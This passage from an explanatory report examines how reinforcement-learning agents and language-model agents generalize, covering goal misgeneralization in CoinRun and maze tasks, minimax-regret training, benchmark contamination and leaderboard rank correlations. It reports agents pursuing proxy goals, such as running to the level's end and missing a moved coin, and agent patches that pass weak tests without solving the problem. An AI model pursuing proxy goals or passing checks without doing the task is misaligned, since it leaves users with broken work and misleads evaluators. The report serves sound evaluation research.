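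The amount of variation needed depends on the task. In a maze where the cheese was always in the top right corner during training, agents went to that corner even when the cheese was moved. When training instead placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner, agents continued to rely on location until the region was quite large.

Even when training includes such levels, it may not be possible to tell from the average ID return which agents have learned the right goal. If 2% of levels have a random coin, the seekers in the invented example lead the runners by 4 points on those levels but by only 0.08 across all levels. The tester would need about 6,000 episodes per agent for a difference of 0.08 to equal two standard errors. On the random-coin levels alone, the difference would be about four standard errors with 30 episodes per agent. A benchmark should therefore report returns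 on these levels separately.

The designer can also leave training unchanged and separate the coin from the end of the level only in the test. This avoids the fault of the misspecified image benchmarks, which left misleading cues in place. OpenAI's *Quantifying generalization in reinforcement learning* describes a variant of CoinRun with several coins scattered at random across platforms, where agents occasionally have to backtrack. An agent that only ran right would miss some of the coins.

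Both approaches require the designer to guess which substitute goal an agent might learn. Moving the test coin is obvious once someone notices that the coin is always at the end. It is harder to anticipate that an agent might recognise a yellow line by only the red or green part of its colour.

### Training on the levels where the agent fails

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, 2025) studied how to prevent goal misgeneralization when levels that separate the true goal from a substitute goal, or *proxy*, are rare. They call a level *distinguishing* if some policy that is optimal for the proxy is not optimal for the true goal. A CoinRun level with the coin in the middle is an example.

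Their first theorem explains why ordinary training can fail. If returns lie between 0 and 1 and a share α of training levels are distinguishing, a policy that perfectly pursues the proxy loses at most α in average return. If training can stop at any policy whose average return is within ε of the best possible, it can therefore stop at this one when α is at most ε.

Their proposed remedy uses *regret*, here the difference between the best possible return on a level and the agent's own. An adversary chooses the levels with the highest regret for the agent to train on. A runner has high regret when the coin is in the middle, so such levels become common even if they were originally rare. The second theorem guarantees that a policy within ε of the ideal solution to this problem loses at most ε on any new mixture of the available levels.

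The researchers tested the idea in three grid worlds. With ordinary training on randomly drawn levels, agents pursued the proxy until distinguishing levels made up about 10% of the total in two of the worlds and about 1% in the third. In a maze with cheese usually in one corner, ordinary training needed 10%, while all the regret-based methods worked at 1%. The most advanced method, which also edits levels and uses the best possible return on each, worked in all three worlds at every non-zero share tested, down to one level in 100,000.

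That method needs information that is rarely available outside a small grid world. A more practical version estimates the best possible return as the highest return the agent has achieved so far. In a world where the agent collects keys to open chests, the level-editing method with this estimate did worse than ordinary training. Chests were rare in the distinguishing levels, so the agent seldom achieved a high return by chance, and the regret estimates were misleading.

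The original set had no distinguishing levels, so the level-editing method worked only if its edits could create some. The reward also has to be correct on those levels, as it is in CoinRun, where the agent receives 10 for reaching the coin wherever it is.

Armstrong and colleagues tried a different approach that needs no rewards from the test levels. Their agent explored 50 levels with moved coins and produced two hypotheses about what the reward had been for. A person could choose between them by comparing two pictures. After further training on the chosen hypothesis, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of test levels, compared with 59.13% for the standard agent. A version that pursued both hypotheses without human help reached 65.42%. Part of the gain may come from the extra practice on levels with moved coins. The result is also hard for others to check because the algorithm is proprietary.

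## Language-model agents: rankings across benchmarks and shifts

Testers usually report a language-model agent's success rate, the share of tasks it completes, rather than a return. The agent's actions might include running a search, editing a file or writing an answer. A program usually checks whether the agent has completed a task by comparing its final answer with a known one or by running tests on its code. As with the robot arms, the success rate can serve as the average return.

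Some benchmarks use another language model as the grader, which adds a source of error. In *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues cite an industrial benchmark on which agreement involving the model grader was 0.61, compared with 0.74 to 0.82 among human experts, where 1 is perfect agreement.

### Which tests are in-distribution?

The CoinRun researchers knew exactly which levels their agents had trained on. Developers of language models often keep their training data secret, so a tester may not know whether a benchmark's tasks resemble that data. The same benchmark can be in-distribution for one model and out-of-distribution for another, in which case its public scores mix the two kinds of results.

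Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, distinguish leakage, where test data end up in the training data, from *training on the test task*, where developers use their knowledge of the evaluation tasks during training. They don't consider the second practice improper, but it still distorts comparisons. Keeping the test questions secret does not prevent this, because a model trained on thousands of similar questions has an advantage on new ones.

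In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) estimated how much models' unequal preparation for benchmarks affects their rankings. They ranked 61 open models on 24 benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice tests, before and after giving every model the same fine-tuning on each benchmark's training questions. The average Kendall's tau between two benchmarks rose from 0.52 to 0.76, with increases for 274 of the 276 pairs. Two randomly chosen models therefore kept their order from one benchmark to another about 76% of the time before fine-tuning and 88% after.

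The ranking after equal preparation is more useful to a buyer who will fine-tune a model for a task. Buyers who will use the model as it is need the direct score, regardless of what produced it. The same distinction applies to frozen and retrained traffic controllers.

### Models with a known reinforcement-learning stage

Researchers who do the last stage of training themselves at least know what that stage contained. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train two small Qwen2.5 models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, on question-answering benchmarks. The reward depended on whether the final answer was correct, so accuracy is the return here. The models answer each question in a single response, without tools, so they are simpler than most agents.

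The researchers trained one copy of a model on a benchmark's training questions and another on the test questions themselves, then scored both on the test questions. The *Oracle Performance Gap* is

gap = (A_test − A_train) / A_test

where A_train and A_test are the accuracies of the two copies. These are the results for the 7B model:

| Benchmark | Before RL | RL on training questions | RL on test questions | Gap |
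|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 68.80% | 74.04% | 74.00% | −0.05% |
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 88.40% | 91.72% | 91.87% | 0.16% |
| DeepScaler (competition problems) | 35.70% | 42.36% | 42.64% | 0.66% |
| HeadQA (medical exams) | 52.24% | 75.20% | 75.60% | 0.53% |

With supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce worked solutions, the gap ranged from about 5% to 36%. Chen, Zhang and colleagues conclude that the training and test questions are so alike that doing well on unseen questions is no longer enough to show generalisation.

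Another possible explanation is that reinforcement learning may have taught the models little about individual questions and mostly improved how they use what they had already learned. The 7B model reached 73.64% on MATH after training on only a tenth of the training questions, and the copy trained on the test questions still got a quarter of them wrong. If this explanation is right, the gap would be small on many benchmarks, including well-designed ones.

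Supervised fine-tuning is also a poor basis for comparison here. After fine-tuning on the MATH test questions, the 7B model scored 64.20%, lower than with no further training. For HeadQA, the published accuracies at both model sizes are the same with and without supervised training on the test questions, which looks like a copying error.

*Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (Wang and Heckel, 2026) gives some support to the second explanation. Wang and Heckel compared a 7B mathematics model with published variants that other groups had improved by reinforcement learning or supervised training. The variants' reported scores were on average 27 points higher than the original model's. Wang and Heckel then trained every model in the same two stages. The first stage used reinforcement learning on one question with a known answer. The second used the benchmark's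 own questions without their answers and rewarded responses that matched the model's majority answer.

After this practice, the variants' average lead over the original model almost disappeared, and the original model beat several of them. Variants trained on the output of a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, kept an advantage. The ranking by direct scores therefore partly reflected the models' familiarity with this kind of test, although some of the initial lead may come from differences in how the papers ran their tests.

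### Gains nearby and losses far away

Chen, Zhang and colleagues also tested what happens when the questions move away from the training data. They took 44,785 problems and used a language encoder to turn each one into a list of numbers, so that problems with similar meanings had similar lists. They grouped the problems into three clusters, trained the models by reinforcement learning on the 2,000 problems nearest the centre of one cluster, and sorted the rest into five equal bins by distance from those 2,000. The test used 80 problems from each bin. The table gives the change in accuracy compared with the same model before this training, in percentage points:

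| Model | Nearest bin | Second | Third | Fourth | Farthest bin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | +2.25 | +1.25 | 0.00 | −1.00 | −3.75 |
| 7B | +7.25 | +6.50 | +5.00 | +1.25 | −2.50 |

The losses in the farthest bin are small for an 80-problem test, where 2.5 points is two problems. If training changed the outcome on 15% of the problems, the standard error of the difference would be about 4 points. The steady decline in both models is better evidence than either loss alone, but both models were tested on the same problems, and the bins may differ in difficulty as well as distance.

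Taken at face value, the result means that the trained 7B model ranks above the untrained one near the training data and below it far away. Chen, Zhang and colleagues do not report a rank correlation, but their figures show how one could fall. Imagine a population of models of which half, chosen at random, have had this training. Each model's general skill raises its near and far scores equally, and has a standard deviation of g points across the population. The training adds 7.25 points to the near score and takes 2.5 from the far score, which contributes standard deviations of 3.63 and 1.25 in opposite directions. The Pearson correlation between near and far scores is then

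r = (g² − 4.53) / √((g² + 13.14)(g² + 1.56))

r is 0.89 when g is 10 points, 0.64 when g is 5, and −0.05 when g is 2. The near score would therefore predict far performance well among models of very different skill, but among models of similar skill it would mainly identify those that had been trained on nearby problems.

An average can also hide a change in ranking. The researchers trained five copies of the 7B model, each on MATH problems of one difficulty level. Their average accuracies across problems of all five levels were between 78.6% and 80.1%, but a new calculation from the published results gives a rho of −0.5 between their rankings on the easiest and hardest problems. However, these were training problems, and the copy trained on the hardest level scored 64% on the same hardest-level problems it had been trained on. In a separate test on new problems at the hardest level, models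 trained on the five levels scored between 47.5% and 55%, a difference of probably three problems out of 40.

In another test, the models had to follow a false rule stated in the problem, such as doing addition before multiplication. The RL-trained 7B model's accuracy fell from 74.8% on ordinary problems to 41.2%, and the 3B model's fell from 64.2% to 36.0%. The 7B model still scored higher, but comparing two models gives little evidence about ranking. It is also unclear whether reinforcement learning contributed to the fall without the untrained models' scores on this test.

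### Predictive validity of agent leaderboards

The agents in the rest of this section combine language models with other software. Their training is mixed or undisclosed, so their rankings are not direct evidence about reinforcement learning.

Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues want leaderboards to report predictive validity, the correlation between agents' ranks on the benchmark and their ranks outside it. They propose three tests, in order of increasing shift:

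1. Hold back a random part of the benchmark.
2. Rank the agents on all but one type of equipment and test them on the type left out, such as hydraulic pumps.
3. Reword the tasks without changing what they ask, for example by renaming a machine or adding irrelevant details.

They also propose a score for individual agents, which is the agent's average result minus penalties for how much its rank varies across the three tests and how much its results vary between tasks. This score differs from predictive validity, which is a property of a benchmark and a population of agents rather than of a single agent. The rank penalty also applies whether an agent's rank rises or falls, so an agent that climbs from tenth to second under one shift loses points.

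The proposal has not yet been tested at large scale, as Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues acknowledge. They cite two results as early evidence. The first comes from Exgentic, presented by Bandel, Yehudai and colleagues in *General Agent Evaluation* (2026). According to Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, rank correlations between Exgentic's six varied benchmarks ranged from 0.32 to 0.85. Neither benchmark in a pair is necessarily in-distribution, so these values measure agreement between tests more than robustness to a stated shift.

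Their account omits the number of agents, which makes the range hard to interpret. Six benchmarks make 15 pairs. If the true rho were 0.65 for every pair and the study had 15 agents, the lowest and highest sample values would typically be about 0.2 and 0.87 by chance. With 100 agents, they would be about 0.52 and 0.75, so the reported range would suggest that some pairs really agree better than others.

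The second result comes from the industrial-maintenance contest that Patel, Shyalika and colleagues analysed in their retrospective. The contest had 149 registered teams, but the execution track's rho of −0.13 (interval roughly −0.64 to 0.45) is based on only 13 entries. The average score in this track fell by only 1.4 points on the hidden scenarios, but the ranking changed. The public leader dropped from 72.73% to 45.45%, and two other teams rose from 45.45% to 63.64%.

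Each test had only 11 scenarios, so those changes amount to the leader going from eight successes to five and the other two from five to seven. An 11-scenario score near 55% has a standard error of about 15 points if the outcomes are independent. If the teams' true scores had a standard deviation of 10 points, the reliability of each test would be about 0.31, and even a perfect correlation between true scores would appear as a rho of about 0.31. These estimates are somewhat low, because all teams faced the same scenarios and differences in difficulty partly cancel.

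Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues count the rho of −0.13 as partial support for their view because it is below their threshold of 0.85. But with tests this short, rho would probably fall below 0.85 even if the true ranking were the same on both. The threshold therefore needs to be paired with a minimum reliability for both tests.

### The same patches under stricter tests

Rankings can also change when the tasks and the agents' behaviour stay the same. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real software problems. An agent writes a *patch*, a change to the code, and automated tests check whether it solves the problem. In the SWE-ABS study, Yu, Cao and colleagues used stricter tests to recheck the patches that the top 30 agents had already submitted by the end of 2025.

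One problem required code that converts a password to text before passing it to another program. The original tests included only passwords that were already text, so 25 patches without the conversion passed. The researchers used a language model to write tests for code that the original tests had missed. They then used it to write subtly wrong patches and tests that caught them. The new tests rejected 2,184 of the 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests.

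The rho of 0.82 mentioned earlier comes from the study's main results, but an appendix gives 0.79, and calculating it from the published ranks gives 0.83. Because the same patches were graded both times, random variation between runs cannot explain any of the changes in rank. When a test changes both the tasks and the grading, part of the drop in rho may therefore come from the grading.

Yu, Cao and colleagues found that the new, stricter tests for 53 of the problems wrongly required details specific to the official solution, and corrected them. Excluding those problems gives a rho of 0.86. The number of agents that changed rank is less informative than rho, because an earlier, much milder set of extra tests changed the ranks of 24 of the 30 agents even though rho was 0.98.

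The researchers also regraded 29 language models that all ran in the same simple agent program. The table compares this group with the top 30. Every rho except the first was calculated for this report from the published scores.

| Group | Agents | Original scores | Rho after regrading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 30 agents | 30 | 70.4% to 78.8% | 0.82 |
| One agent program, all models | 29 | 8.0% to 74.4% | 0.99 |
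| Its ten best models | 10 | 64.8% to 74.4% | 0.98 |
| Its next ten models | 10 | 53.6% to 63.4% | 0.81 |

The correlation of 0.99 is partly due to the wide range of scores, since no plausible change in grading would rank a model that scored 8% above one that scored 74%. But the ten best models also kept nearly the same order, even though their scores were within ten points of one another. The top 30 agents are closer together, with neighbours differing by an average of only one or two problems out of 500. They also differ in both their software and their language models, which may make them fail the stricter tests in more varied ways.

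### General capability as a common cause

A larger or newer language model tends to do better at almost everything, so any two benchmarks are likely to correlate across a wide range of models. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) analysed 96 model configurations with scores on 12 benchmarks, some of which test multi-step work with tools. Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, with an average rho of 0.79. Zhu counts one model at different reasoning settings as several configurations, so the 96 are not independent.

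Other studies found similar patterns. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), a single factor explains 75% of the variance across 156 models and ten benchmarks, although the scores come from the same public leaderboard as Zhu's. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports an average Pearson correlation of 0.82 among eight benchmarks, but only 0.04 between a coding test and a test of difficult general knowledge. However, that analysis required only five models per pair of benchmarks.

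Suppose each standardised score is the sum of two parts,

score = λ × general capability + specific skill

where λ is the correlation between the benchmark and general capability. If the specific skills on two benchmarks are unrelated, the correlation between the benchmarks is the product of their λ values. With λ at 0.89 for both, the product is 0.79, the same as Zhu's average. An ID and an OOD test could therefore correlate at 0.79 even if the ID test measured nothing specific to the shift.

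Comparing models of similar general capability can show whether anything else contributes to the correlation. The table gives the expected correlation for all models and for a group with only 30% of the original spread in general capability. In the second row, the specific skills themselves correlate at 0.5.

| What the two tests share | All models | Models of similar capability |
|---|---|---|
| General capability only | 0.79 | 0.25 |
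| General capability and some specific skill | 0.90 | 0.63 |

The two cases would be hard to tell apart across all models, but they differ greatly within the narrower group, which is also the group that matters to someone choosing among leading models. The tester should select this group by scores on other benchmarks, because selecting models with similar ID scores would narrow the ID range and lower the correlation even when the tests share a specific skill. Both tests also have to be long enough, because noise makes up a larger share of the differences between similar models.

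Another approach is to keep all the models and remove a measure of capability statistically. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes an earlier study in which the most important factor correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of model size. Developers of leading models often keep the size secret, so Zhu removed the trend with release date instead. This lowered the main factor's share of the common variance by 14.9 points, from 74.5% to about 60%. Release date therefore accounts for part of the general factor, but models released at the same time still differ in general capability. Those differences could still explain a correlation that remains after the adjustment.

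Zhu also tested whether other benchmarks add information beyond a single general score. With the best-fitting prediction methods, three factors predicted scores on four held-out benchmarks of professional and agentic work better than one factor did, explaining about another 4% of the variance. With methods based on decision trees, one factor predicted better. In these data, a model's general score provides most of the information that other benchmarks can offer about its performance on a new benchmark.

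Every team in the maintenance contest had to use the same language model, Llama 3 70B, so the rho of 0.69 in the planning track cannot come from some teams having a better model. The correlation may still reflect a general difference between careful and careless entries, but it is more informative about choosing among versions of one agent than a similar correlation across models of many sizes would be. The fixed model may also help to explain the execution result. The plan was fixed in that track too, so teams could change only the code that carried it out, which left few real differences to detect with 11 scenarios.
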